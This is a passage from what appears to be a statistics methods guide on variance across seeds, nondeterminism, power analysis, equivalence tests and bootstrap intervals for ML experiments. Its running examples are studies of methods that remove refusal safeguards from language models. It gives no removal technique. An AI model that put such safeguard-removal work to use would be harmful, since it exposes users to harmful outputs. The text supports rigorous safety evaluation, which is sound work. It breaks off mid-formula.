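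Sources can also interact, so their separate variances need not add up to the total. When Yang and Park combined the initial weights of ten models with one another's data orders, a model's original score did not predict how well its initial weights would do with other orders. A sweep meant to estimate the total variance should redraw every relevant source in each run. Changing one source at a time helps identify where the variation comes from.

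Holding a relevant source constant makes a sweep look more precise than it is. If each of k runs has variance V, and the frozen source creates an average correlation ρ between them, Bouthillier and colleagues give the variance of their mean as

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρV.

The second term barely changes as k grows. With ρ = 0.1, the mean of 100 runs is only about as precise as the mean of nine independent runs. The frozen choice shifts all the runs together, so its effect doesn't show up in the spread between them.

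Runs that draw their examples from one limited pool are correlated too, because their datasets overlap. *Beyond Differences* (2026) makes its significance test more conservative to allow for this. It also found that, on one measure, random variation in which test examples were drawn accounted for a median 88% of the variance in differences between methods, so more seeds would have helped little.

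*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats the model, the scoring method and the temperature (how randomly a model picks its words) as the researcher's choices rather than random draws. Repeating runs under one scoring method cannot average out that method's effect, so researchers should try several methods and report the results of each.

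### Checking what the seed controls

A setting named "seed" may control less than researchers assume. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports standard deviations over three seeds, but its software never passed the seed to the training-data shuffler, so all three runs used the same data order. The paper discloses this and describes its figures as lower bounds on the full variation. That is true only on average over data orders, since a particular order may give an unusually large spread.

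Researchers can catch such errors before a sweep starts. Two short runs with the same seeds should match, and changing the seed for any one source of randomness should change the result. Bouthillier and colleagues tested each source with five seeds, training five times per seed. They also interrupted and resumed training, and found many bugs through these tests. One of their five tasks still gave different results with every seed fixed, so they trained it 200 times with fixed seeds to measure the variation they could not control.

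### Why the same seed can give different output

Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network with a limited number of digits and round the result of each addition. The total can therefore depend on the order of the additions. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

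Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts, and how they split them can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests they process together. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason language-model services give varying answers even at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable next token (a word or word fragment). The lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time, which counts against the common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. When the lab changed the batch size, the result for the same row of numbers changed. Users cannot control how many other requests share a batch with theirs, so the variation looks random to them.

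When two tokens have almost equal probabilities, a rounding error can change which one the model picks, and all later text then follows from that choice. Thinking Machines Lab sent a large model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that added numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

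Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much this affects scores by testing models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, the standard deviation of one reasoning model's accuracy across the combinations was 9.15 pp on AIME'24, or less than three of the 30 problems, and 1.04 pp on a set of 500 problems. With a 32-bit format, these fell to zero and 0.12 pp. Models that wrote shorter answers usually varied less. Yuan and colleagues recommend either sampling answers repeatedly and reporting error bars, or using the 32-bit format if each model gets only one run at temperature zero.

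Refusal labels can also flip between supposedly identical runs, so researchers should evaluate every method with the same batch size, number format and type of GPU.

Rounding also affects training. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing a single bit of the initial weights led to a vastly different final model. But different final models do not always score very differently, as Dufour and colleagues found when they fixed every seed of their image generator.

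### Pairing runs

Two methods can share a starting model, a data order or a test set. Taking differences within each pair then removes whatever affects both methods equally. The variance of the difference is

σ²_A + σ²_B − 2ρσ_Aσ_B,

where ρ is the correlation between paired scores. If both standard deviations are 3 pp, a correlation of 0.8 reduces the standard deviation of the difference from 4.2 to 1.9 pp.

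*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared two training methods this way with three seeds. On a grammar test, the baseline's scores spanned 1.6 points, while the paired differences ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so the sign of the effect still changed between seeds. In every category of practical tasks, the sign was the same for all three seeds, which is better evidence of a real effect.

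*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) found that pairing helped in an economic simulation when runs with the same seed had positively correlated results. Giving two methods the same seed does not guarantee such a correlation. The seed fixes the sequence of pseudo-random numbers, but if method B uses some of them to initialise extra weights before it shuffles the data, it will shuffle differently from method A. The two methods' results may then be no more correlated than if the seeds were different.

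With five runs per method, pairing uncorrelated runs also makes a 95% interval about 20% wider on average, without any benefit. The paired interval uses a multiplier of 2.78 because it rests on five differences, while an unpaired interval for two methods with similar spreads can use 2.31. Researchers can create real pairs by using a separate generator for each source of randomness, or by saving one data order and giving it to both methods. For comparisons of refusal-removal methods, the most natural pair is two methods applied to the same starting model. Researchers have to decide whether to pair before they see the results, or they could pick whichever analysis favours their method.

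The hardware used and when a run takes place can also favour one method. Krishnamachari advises running both methods on each machine, in random order, so that a change in conditions during the experiment does not affect only one of them.

### Tuning inside the run

Each method needs comparable tuning. If researchers try 200 settings for their own method and use the default ones for a rival, the gap in results partly reflects the extra tuning. The simplest rule is to give each method the same number of trials. If one method takes much more computing time per run, giving each the same total computing time may be fairer. The paper should state which rule the researchers used.

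The result of a hyperparameter search also depends on chance. If the claim covers the whole procedure, including tuning, every run needs its own search. Otherwise all runs use hyperparameters from the same search, and the spread between them leaves out the variation between searches. Ten runs, each with its own 200-trial search, take about 2,000 trainings, compared with about 210 for one search followed by ten runs.

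Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost by searching for hyperparameters only once. Estimating a mean from 100 full repetitions, each with its own search, took 1,070 hours, while one search followed by 100 runs took 21. When those 100 runs varied only the initial weights, which was the usual practice, the estimate was at best as accurate as one from two full repetitions. When they varied everything except the search, the estimate was as accurate as one from 2 to 100 full repetitions, depending on the task. Varying more sources takes no extra compute, so it is the better choice, but does not reliably replace repeated searches. Researchers who search only once should limit their claim to the method with the settings they chose.

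All of this tuning must use development prompts that are not in the final test. The best of several settings, like the best of several runs, tends to look better than it is. If twenty equally good settings have test scores with a standard deviation of 2 pp, the best one will look about 3.7 pp too good on average. Rerunning that setting with new seeds removes only part of this error, because the setting may suit the particular test prompts. The same applies to choosing when to stop training and to adjusting the judge. Yang and Park, for example, report the highest accuracy each model reached during fine-tuning, which overstates the accuracy of every model in their sweep.

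The seed is not a setting to tune. Yuan and Zobel point out that choosing a seed by its validation score is defensible only if that seed will also work well in practice. In *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation*, Williams and Schuler (2026) describe a statistician who finds no effect in a drug trial, changes the seed, finds a significant effect and submits that result. They call this a form of p-hacking, or varying an analysis until it gives a significant result.

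### What to fix in advance

Before the first run, researchers should write down the estimand, the seeds, the tuning budget and the analysis. Krishnamachari also recommends naming one primary measure and sticking to it, because researchers with many measures can emphasise whichever looks best. If they publish the plan with a date, readers can see any later changes.

The plan also needs a rule for failed runs. If a machine crashes, the researchers can restart the run with the same seed. If training finishes but produces a useless model, they should include it in the average because it is a result of the method. Dropping such runs would make the method look better and more stable. *Persuasion Index* (2026) reports that a text classifier trained with ten seeds had a mean accuracy of 0.697 on one dataset, with a standard deviation of 0.139. It also reports a run that never correctly identified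 a positive example. Researchers should report missing runs too. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* shows that one method had three seeds and the other four, and marks the run that never took place.

### What to store and release

A table of means is too little for anyone to check a sweep. The most useful record has one row for each response, listing the method, starting model, seed, prompt and judge's label. From it, readers can compute paired differences, resample runs and prompts, or try another estimand. The release should also include:

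- the full seed list, with the sources that each seed controls
- failed and missing runs, with the reasons
- every setting that the researchers tried, and its development score
- software and driver versions, GPU type and number, batch size and number format
- the code that turns the stored results into the published tables

Studies that use hosted models need extra records because providers can change the models. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI warns that identical requests can produce slightly different outputs and provides a "system fingerprint" to help users track changes. Researchers who use a hosted model as a judge should save the fingerprint and every raw response. In a study of refusal removal, they can publish the labels while keeping the altered models and harmful responses private. Anyone checking the judge would then need controlled access to those responses.

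These records support two kinds of reproduction. A bit-identical reproduction repeats a run with the same seed, code and hardware and gets exactly the same output. This helps to find bugs and confirms where a published number came from, but it gives no information about other seeds. A statistical reproduction uses new seeds, and perhaps other hardware, to check whether the estimates agree within their uncertainty.

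*Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) provides an example of both retesting and retraining. Testing a stored model again produced identical programs, although one score moved from 0.1883 to 0.1888 because a program ran out of time in only one of the two tests. The researchers then retrained both methods with two new seeds, using two GPUs instead of four. The original scores were within 0.0015 of the new averages, while the two methods differed by 0.042 to 0.050. Because both methods had the same mix of two-GPU and four-GPU runs, a hardware effect common to both would not have biased the comparison.

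Statistical reproduction needs a stated tolerance. Williams and Schuler call an estimate stable if the probability that two seeds give answers at least ε apart is at most δ. The same definition can be applied to whole sweeps. If a method's run-to-run standard deviation is 3 pp, the means of two independent ten-run sweeps will differ by more than 2.6 pp about 5% of the time. A second team whose mean is 2 pp away from the first team's has therefore not contradicted the first result.

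## Choosing the number of seeds

The number of runs a sweep needs depends on how much scores vary between runs and on the smallest difference worth detecting. Researchers can calculate this number with a power analysis before the sweep starts. If they keep adding runs until a difference becomes significant, the false positive rate will be higher than the test's stated rate.

### The power formula

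Suppose researchers run two methods n times each, with separate seeds, and both have a run-to-run standard deviation of σ. Each method's mean has variance σ²/n, so the difference between the means has variance 2σ²/n and a standard error of σ√(2/n).

The researchers then choose two probabilities. The significance level is the chance of declaring a difference when the methods have equal means, usually 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a true difference of a given size, usually 80%. A two-sided test at the 5% level declares a difference when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction. If the true difference is Δ, the observed gaps scatter around Δ, and 80% of them exceed the point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% power, that point must be no lower than the 1.96 threshold, so Δ must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors. Solving for n gives

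n = 2σ²(z_sig + z_power)² / Δ²

- n is the number of runs per method
- σ is the run-to-run standard deviation
- Δ is the smallest true difference the researchers want to detect
- z_sig is the threshold for the significance level, 1.96 for a two-sided 5% test
- z_power is the allowance for power, 0.84 for 80% and 1.28 for 90%

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) applies the formula with σ = 5 pp and 80% power. Detecting differences of 5, 3 and 2 pp takes 16, 44 and 99 runs per method, respectively. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it.

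The formula treats σ as known, but the researcher has to estimate it from the runs for the final test. The small-sample correction replaces both z values with values from Student's t distribution with 2(n − 1) degrees of freedom. Those values depend on n, so the researcher starts with the uncorrected n and recalculates it until it stops changing.

| True difference, with σ = 5 pp | Runs per method | With the small-sample correction |
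|---|---|---|
| 10 pp | 4 | 6 |
| 5 pp | 16 | 17 |
| 3 pp | 44 | 45 |
| 2 pp | 99 | 100 |

The σ in the formula must come from independent runs. Verma warns against using the variation between checkpoints of one run, or the uncertainty from a limited test set, instead.

A less variable procedure also needs fewer runs. In one of Verma's experiments, a version of the model stored in 4-bit numbers had about a third of the standard deviation of the 16-bit version. The number of runs needed depends on σ², so it fell from 56 to about 7. But those 7 runs would measure the 4-bit version, which may not be the one the researchers care about.

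For paired runs, the formula uses the standard deviation of the differences within pairs, s_d:

n = s_d²(z_sig + z_power)² / Δ²

For paired runs, n is the number of pairs. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, Krishnamachari simplifies the formula to about 8/(Δ/s_d)², where Δ is the difference to detect and s_d is the standard deviation of the paired differences. If both methods have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points (pp) and their paired scores have a correlation of 0.8, s_d is 3.2 pp. Detecting a 3 pp difference requires 9 pairs, or 11 with the small-sample correction, compared with 45 unpaired runs per method.

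### Runs or prompts

The power formula doesn't say how many prompts to use. For that, researchers need the two-level variance from the first section. With n runs and m prompts, each answered once per run, the variance of a method's mean score is

σ²ᵣᵤₙ/n + σ²ₚᵣₒₘₚₜ/m + σ²ₘᵢₓ/(n·m)

The last term now includes the randomness of individual answers. The same formula works for the difference between two methods tested on the same list of prompts. In that case, the prompt term covers only the tendency of some prompts to favour one method.

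*Memory or a Clock?* shows how to estimate the parts of the variance from a table with a row for each run and a column for each test item. The variance of the run averages is σ²ᵣᵤₙ + σ²ₘᵢₓ/m, where m is the number of test items, so subtracting an estimate of σ²ₘᵢₓ/m gives an estimate of σ²ᵣᵤₙ. If the result is negative, the paper reports zero.

Suppose a method's models refuse 20% of prompts on average, with standard deviations of 3 percentage points for runs, 30 for prompts and 26 for the mixed term. The last two are large because each answer is either a refusal or not. The table gives the standard error of the method's mean refusal rate, first for claims about all prompts of the same kind and then for claims about this list only. The second standard error omits the prompt term.

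| Runs | Prompts | Standard error, all similar prompts | Standard error, this list only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 3.5 pp | 1.8 pp |
| 10 | 100 | 3.3 pp | 1.3 pp |
| 5 | 200 | 2.6 pp | 1.6 pp |
| 5 | 2,000 | 1.5 pp | 1.4 pp |
| 10 | 2,000 | 1.2 pp | 1.0 pp |
| 5 | 4,000 | 1.4 pp | 1.4 pp |

With 100 prompts and a claim about similar prompts, the next unit of compute should buy prompts. With 2,000, it should buy runs. For a claim about a fixed list, doubling the runs always reduces the error more than doubling the prompts, but it may also cost far more. The best number of prompts per run is then

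m = √[(σ²ₘᵢₓ/σ²ᵣᵤₙ) × (cost of training one run / cost of one answer)]

If training a model costs as much as generating and judging 10,000 answers, this gives a break-even point of about 870 prompts. The budget is better spent on extra prompts up to that number and on extra runs beyond it.

Measured cases differ in whether more test data would help. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* measured the worst accent group's error rate divided by the best group's, and enlarged the test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings. The interval from resampling recordings became nine times narrower, partly because the smallest accent group grew from 51 recordings to 1,500. The standard deviation across training seeds barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.22, so adding still more recordings would not have helped.

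In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, which involved no training, differences between test items accounted for about 80% of the variance. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan, based on a 30-item pilot, that added new items first and new prompt wordings once the items ran out. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) similarly derives that, for a fixed number of responses, one response to each of many prompts gives a lower variance than several responses to fewer prompts. The derivation assumes that new prompts are available at no extra cost.

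The choice of measure can also change how many seeds are needed. *Memory or a Clock?* trained two kinds of agent with 30 seeds each and re-evaluated every agent three times. Detecting a gap of 10 percentage points in the agents' final success rate would take about ten pairs of runs. Detecting the same gap would take about a hundred pairs if each run were scored only on whether the agent learned the task, because 76% of the variance in that yes-or-no score is evaluation noise. Studies of refusal removal lose precision in the same way if they record only whether each model counts as "broken" instead of its refusal rate.

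### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

If σ is 5 percentage points and each method has five runs, a test has only a 29% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points, so it will usually miss the difference. Krishnamachari points out that a non-significant result can occur either because the methods perform equally well or because the experiment was too small.

Underpowered studies also overestimate the differences they find. In this example, the observed gap must reach about 7.3 pp to be significant, so a true difference of 5 pp reaches significance only when chance inflates the observed gap.

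A paper that wants to claim two methods perform equally well needs an equivalence test. The researchers first choose a margin, δ, the largest difference they would treat as unimportant. The test then starts from the assumption that the methods differ by at least δ, and the data have to rule this out. It does so with two one-sided tests, often abbreviated TOST. If D is the observed difference and SE its standard error, both of these conditions must hold:

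(D + δ)/SE > t and (D − δ)/SE < −t

where t is the one-sided 5% threshold. The first condition rules out a true difference of −δ or lower, and the other rules out +δ or higher. Together they are the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the true difference can't be beyond both margins at once, so the chance of a false declaration is still at most about 5%. Krishnamachari uses a 95% interval, which is stricter.

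Suppose two refusal-removal methods differ by 0.8 percentage points (pp) after ten runs each, with a standard error of 1.0 pp. The 90% interval runs from −0.9 to 2.5 pp, so the methods count as equivalent with a margin of 3 pp but not with a margin of 2 pp. Researchers must fix the margin before seeing the data, because otherwise they could always pick one just wide enough to claim equivalence. The margin should be the smallest difference that would change a decision, such as whether an auditor treats one model's safeguards as more durable than another's.

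### How many runs equivalence takes

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, worked out how many runs these tests need. They began with a study by Knopov that compared two ways of training an image model, with two runs each. The study measured how well the models recognised images unlike their training data, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher "unfamiliar" score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

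The two methods averaged 0.702 and 0.708. The study used an equivalence margin of 0.01, chosen only during the analysis, because a smaller gain wouldn't justify the more complicated method. The observed difference was within this margin, but the 90% confidence interval extended beyond it on both sides, from −0.032 to 0.043, so the test did not show equivalence.

With two runs per method, the experiment had almost no chance of showing that the methods were equivalent. Under the equal-variance calculation, the confidence interval extended 2.92 standard errors, or about 0.023, to each side, more than twice the equivalence margin. It could fit within the margin only if the runs agreed unusually closely. In simulations with the same run-to-run variance, two runs per method showed equivalence about 3% of the time, even when the methods were identical.

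For two identical methods, the number of runs needed is

n = 2σ²(z_sig + z_both)² / δ²

Here z_sig is 1.645, because each test is one-sided. z_both is 1.28, because the estimate can miss in either direction, which splits the 20% chance of failure into 10% per side. With the study's standard deviation of 0.0080 and the small-sample correction, 80% power requires about 12 runs per method at a margin of 0.01, 45 at a margin of 0.005, and about 5 at a margin of 0.02. Five is the smallest number of runs for which Knopov and Shvai trust the formula.

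These figures assume the methods are exactly equal. If the true difference were the observed 0.0056, 12 runs would give only 36% power, and reaching 80% would take about 42 runs. The standard deviation is also very uncertain because it comes from four runs. Even with favourable assumptions, the required number of runs could be anywhere from 4 to about 430. The estimate of 12 runs is therefore a rough guide, but the conclusion that two runs were too few is much firmer.

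Knopov and Shvai also tested the formula on 1,000 small image classifiers and on the 25 MultiBERTs of Sellam and colleagues. Its error was at most 5 pp where it predicted at least 20% power and there were at least five runs per method. The number of runs needed depends heavily on the task. Five runs per method would be enough to certify a margin of 1 pp on a test of sentiment in text. The same margin would take 636 runs per method on a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy varied by 6.1 pp between runs. Even a 5 pp margin on that test would take 27.

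An easy mistake in choosing σ is to add a separate allowance for the choice of test items when every run uses the same test list. The standard deviation of the observed scores already includes any test noise that affects the comparison on that list. Adding the allowance would have raised the number of runs required for the sentiment comparison from 5 to 20.

A difference can be statistically significant and still negligible. In the same data, two learning rates gave accuracies 0.40 pp apart on a larger sentence-comparison test, with a 90% interval of 0.28 to 0.52 pp. The interval excludes zero, but the two settings are equivalent within 1 pp.

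### Pilot runs

Researchers rarely know σ in advance, so they estimate it from a few pilot runs. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) demonstrated this with two versions of a reinforcement-learning algorithm that controls a simulated running animal. In a pilot of five runs each, the versions averaged 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.10). They calculated that five runs each would miss a true difference of that size 51% of the time, and ten runs each 19% of the time. When they ran each version ten times, the difference was significant (p = 0.0037).

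Their calculation used a one-sided threshold, and a two-sided one would have required about 13 runs. The calculation also took Δ from the pilot's observed gap, which is noisy. It is safer to set Δ to the smallest difference that matters, as Krishnamachari recommends, and take only σ from the pilot.

But σ is hard to estimate from a few runs. The table shows how far the true standard deviation could be from an estimate from pilot runs if scores are normally distributed.

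| Pilot runs | 95% range for the true σ, as a multiple of the estimate | Resulting range for the runs needed | Multiplier for an upper 80% bound on σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 | 0.3 to 39 times | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 | 0.4 to 8.3 times | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 | 0.5 to 3.3 times | 1.3 |
| 20 | 0.8 to 1.5 | 0.6 to 2.1 times | 1.2 |

Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated from their three Greek runs that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 pp, with 90% power would take about 11 runs per method, and that detecting an effect of 3.2 pp would take about 40. The 11 would fall to 3 if the true σ were at the low end of their interval and rise to about 400 if it were at the high end. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* calculates from six runs that detecting a change of 0.5 in its accent measure would take 94 seeds, which it calls "more than anyone will train".

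Low estimates of σ are the most harmful because they lead researchers to plan too few runs. In an example from Colas and colleagues, detecting a difference of 0.9 standard deviations takes 17 runs per method. If a five-run pilot underestimated σ by 40%, which is unlucky but not rare, the researchers would plan only 7 runs per method. Colas and colleagues recommend pilots of at least 20 runs and a final sample larger than the formula gives.

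A remedy that takes less compute is to use an upper bound on σ in the formula instead of the estimate. An upper 80% bound exceeds the true σ in 80% of pilots, again assuming a bell curve. Two methods with similar spreads can share one estimate. With five pilot runs of each method, the bound is 1.32 times the shared estimate, so an estimate of 5 pp gives a bound of 6.6 pp. Detecting a 5 pp difference then takes 29 runs per method instead of 17.

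Knopov and Shvai tried both approaches on their 1,000 classifiers. In each of 5,000 simulated experiments, they drew a pilot of five runs per method, calculated n for 80% power, and drew that many fresh runs. When they used the pilot's estimate directly, they certified equivalence in 66% of experiments at the wider margin and 60% at the tighter one, and two-thirds of the pilots led to too few runs. With the upper bound, the rates rose to 80% and 78%. The average total across both methods, including the pilot, rose from 34 to 50 runs at the wider margin and from 77 to 121 at the tighter one. These results come from one collection of tiny networks, but the main cause of the shortfall, that the estimated standard deviation is more often too low than too high, is general.

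The simplest procedure is to leave the pilot runs out of the final test. If researchers reuse them, the number of runs depends on some of the data they are testing, so they would have to check separately that the false-alarm rate is still correct.

### When only three to five runs are affordable

A few seeds per method are enough to detect large differences. For 80% power, the true difference must be about three times the standard deviation across seeds with three runs per method, and about twice with five. If the standard deviation is 3 percentage points, the difference must be roughly 9 points with three runs and 6 with five.

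*DISCOVER* (2026) introduces a way of choosing training examples for models that handle images and text. Three runs were enough to settle one of its comparisons with random selection, but not another. With 10% of the available data, the new method beat random selection in all three pairs of runs, by an average of 3.25 points (95% interval 2.12 to 4.37). With 5% of the data, random selection had scored higher in the original single runs. Over three runs, the new method had the higher average, 12.9 to 10.0, but the standard deviations were 2.3 and 1.4. An unpaired 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 8 points, so neither random selection's original lead nor the new method's later one is reliable.

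Rankings alone can also provide evidence, without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. If two methods are the same and each has five independent runs, the chance that either method's scores all exceed the other's is 2 in 252, or 0.8%. The chance is 2.9% with four runs each and 10% with three, so three runs each can never reach the 5% level with this comparison. For paired runs, the chance that every difference has the same sign is 25% with three pairs and 6.3% with five, so getting below 5% takes at least six pairs.

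Readers should still treat a significant difference at five runs with some caution. Colas and colleagues compared two groups of five runs of the same algorithm and found a significant difference (p = 0.031). When they repeatedly split 42 runs of another algorithm into random groups, the t-test's false-alarm rate at five runs per group was somewhat above the intended 5%, and simple bootstrap intervals did worse. They suggest using a stricter significance level.

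A few runs per method can rule out large differences. If the standard deviation across seeds is 3 percentage points (pp), a 95% interval for the difference between two methods extends about 4.4 pp to each side with five runs per method, and 6.8 pp with three. If the observed difference is 1 pp, five runs are enough to exclude a 10 pp advantage for either method, but five runs are rarely enough to show that two methods are practically equal. Knopov and Shvai showed that two pairs of training settings were equivalent within 1 pp using ten matched runs of each setting. When they repeated the test on every possible selection of five of those runs, it established equivalence in only 7% of selections for one pair and 9% for the other.

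Researchers with many small sweeps can sometimes combine them to answer a shared question. Kirouane and Petrocheilos could not interpret accuracy differences between single runs, but they could measure the effect of one training choice across 15 separately trained models. The effect, 6.9 percentage points, was too consistent to attribute to chance (p = 0.0008), even though it was smaller than the 7.7-point range between seeds.

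A small sweep can easily miss rare failures. If one run in ten fails, five runs will include no failure 59% of the time, and five successes are still compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. Knopov and Shvai warn that missing failures can also lead to false claims of equivalence, because the runs look more consistent than the method really is. A paper with three to five runs should therefore report every score and the confidence interval for the difference, and make no claim about how often the method fails.

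## Building a bootstrap confidence interval

To put a confidence interval around an estimate, researchers need to know how much the estimate would vary if they repeated the study. They can rarely repeat it many times, so Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, proposed drawing new samples from the data they already have. A program recomputes the estimate for each new sample, and the spread of the results approximates the spread across real repetitions.

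When statisticians don't know a population's standard deviation, they use the sample's instead. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, presents the bootstrap as an extension of this familiar practice, in which the whole sample substitutes for the whole population.

### The algorithm

1. Choose the unit to resample, such as a run or a prompt.
2. Draw as many units as the data contain, at random and with replacement, so that some units appear several times and others not at all.
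3. Recompute the whole statistic from the drawn units.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Sort the results and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

In this invented example, refusal-removal methods A and B each have five runs with independent seeds. The table shows the refusal rate of each resulting model.

| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
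| Method A | 12% | 18% | 9% | 22% | 14% | 15% |
| Method B | 21% | 17% | 25% | 19% | 28% | 22% |
| B minus A | 9 pp | −1 pp | 16 pp | −3 pp | 14 pp | 7 pp |

A study would report that A's models refuse 9 pp less often than B's if it used only seed 1, but 1 pp more often if it used only seed 2.

Here the unit of resampling is a run, so for each resample the program draws five of A's runs with replacement and, separately, five of B's. One resample might contain 22, 12, 12, 14 and 18% for A (mean 15.6%) and 25, 19, 25, 21 and 28% for B (mean 23.6%), which gives a gap of 8.0 pp.

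With so few runs, a reader can work out the spread of the resampled gaps by hand. A's rates differ from their mean by −3, 3, −6, 7 and −1 pp. The squares of these differences average 20.8, which is the variance of a single draw. The mean of five draws has a fifth of that variance, 4.16. The same steps give 3.2 for B. The variance of the gap is the sum of the two, 7.36, so its standard error is 2.7 pp. The resampled gaps are close to a bell curve, so the 95% interval is about 7 ± 1.96 × 2.7, or roughly 2 to 12 pp. This interval is too narrow because there are only five runs per method, as the next section explains.

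Earlier guides recommended fewer resamples because computers were slower. Hesterberg cites advice from 1993 that 1,000 are enough for a confidence interval, but recommends 10,000 for routine use and more when a result is borderline, so that two people who analyse the same data do not reach different conclusions because of the resampling. If the true share of resamples below some value is 2.5%, the estimate of that share from r resamples has a standard error of √(0.025 × 0.975/r). Keeping the estimate between 2.25% and 2.75% with 95% probability takes about 15,000 resamples. In the example, each end of the interval would typically shift by about 0.2 pp between repeated analyses with 1,000 resamples, and by 0.07 pp with 10,000. The resampling has its own seed, which researchers should record with the others.

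Drawing more resamples doesn't make the estimate more accurate. The 10,000 resampled gaps centre on the observed 7 pp, so if that figure is too high, their centre is too high as well.

Step 3 uses the whole statistic because any part of the calculation that depends on the data adds uncertainty. If researchers choose the better of two settings by its score and then report that score, they have to repeat the choice for each resample. The bootstrap also works for many statistics other than a difference in means. In the example, A's model refuses less often than B's in 21 of the 25 possible pairings, or 84%, and a program can bootstrap that share in the same way. But the bootstrap fails for extremes, such as the lowest refusal rate a method can produce, because no resample can contain a value below the lowest one observed.

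### Four versions of the interval

The algorithm above gives the percentile interval, the simplest of several versions. Let θ̂ be the estimate from the original data, and let q(p) be the value below which a share p of the resampled estimates fall. The percentile interval runs from

q(0.025) to q(0.975).

The percentile interval is inaccurate when the statistic is biased. If the statistic tends to come out too high by some amount b, the original estimate is too high by b on average, and the resampled estimates are too high by about another b, so the interval is off by about twice the bias.

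The basic interval corrects this by using the resamples to estimate the error rather than the value. If resampled estimates tend to exceed θ̂ by b, then θ̂ probably exceeds the true value by b, and the interval should move down. It runs from

2θ̂ − q(0.975) to 2θ̂ − q(0.025),

which is the percentile interval reflected around θ̂. The reflection causes trouble when the data are skewed, meaning that they have a long tail on one side. Hesterberg's example is a set of 23 telephone repair times with a mean of 16.5 hours and a few very long repairs. The percentile interval is 10.1 to 25.4 hours and the basic interval is 7.6 to 22.9.

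Here the basic interval extends further down than up, which is the wrong direction. A sample with too few long repairs underestimates both the mean and the spread, so a good interval has to reach far above the sample mean to cover the true mean. Even the percentile interval doesn't reach far enough. Hesterberg advises against using the basic interval in practice.

The bias-corrected and accelerated interval, or BCa, keeps the resampled estimates but reads off different percentiles. DiCiccio and Efron (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, give the formula. In place of q(p), the endpoint is q(p′), where

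p′ = Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z_p) / (1 − a(z₀ + z_p)) ).

- Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z
- z_p is the point with a share p of the curve below it, so z_p is −1.96 for p = 0.025
- z₀ is the bias correction, the point on the bell curve that matches the share of resampled estimates below θ̂
- a is the acceleration, which measures how quickly the standard error changes as the true value changes

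If half the resampled estimates fall below θ̂, z₀ is zero. If a is also zero, p′ equals p and the result is the percentile interval. The acceleration a matters for refusal rates near zero, because the standard error is much smaller at a rate of 2% than at 20%.

DiCiccio and Efron applied the BCa formula to blood-cell counts from 20 HIV patients, measured before and after treatment. Their statistic was the variance in the direction in which the patients differ most. They drew 2,000 resamples from a normal distribution fitted to the data, and 59% of the resulting estimates fell below the original estimate of 1.68. That gave z₀ = 0.226, and the acceleration was 0.105. For a 90% interval, the formula replaced the 5th and 95th percentiles with roughly the 16th and 99.5th. The BCa interval was 1.10 to 3.18, while the usual formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, gave 0.80 to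 2.55.

BCa and percentile intervals also give the same answer whatever scale the researcher uses. Hesterberg gives the example of a heart disease study in which people with high blood pressure had about 2.1 times the risk of others. An interval extending 1.96 bootstrap standard errors to each side of that ratio runs from 0.89 to 3.31, which includes 1, the value for equal risk. The same calculation on the logarithm of the ratio, converted back, gives 1.26 to 3.51, which excludes 1. With this method, a researcher could pick the scale that gives the conclusion they prefer. The percentile interval is 1.31 to 3.70 on either scale. A ratio of two refusal rates would raise the same problem.

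The studentized interval, also called bootstrap-t, corrects for standard errors that vary from sample to sample. For each resample, the program computes

t* = (θ* − θ̂) / SE*,

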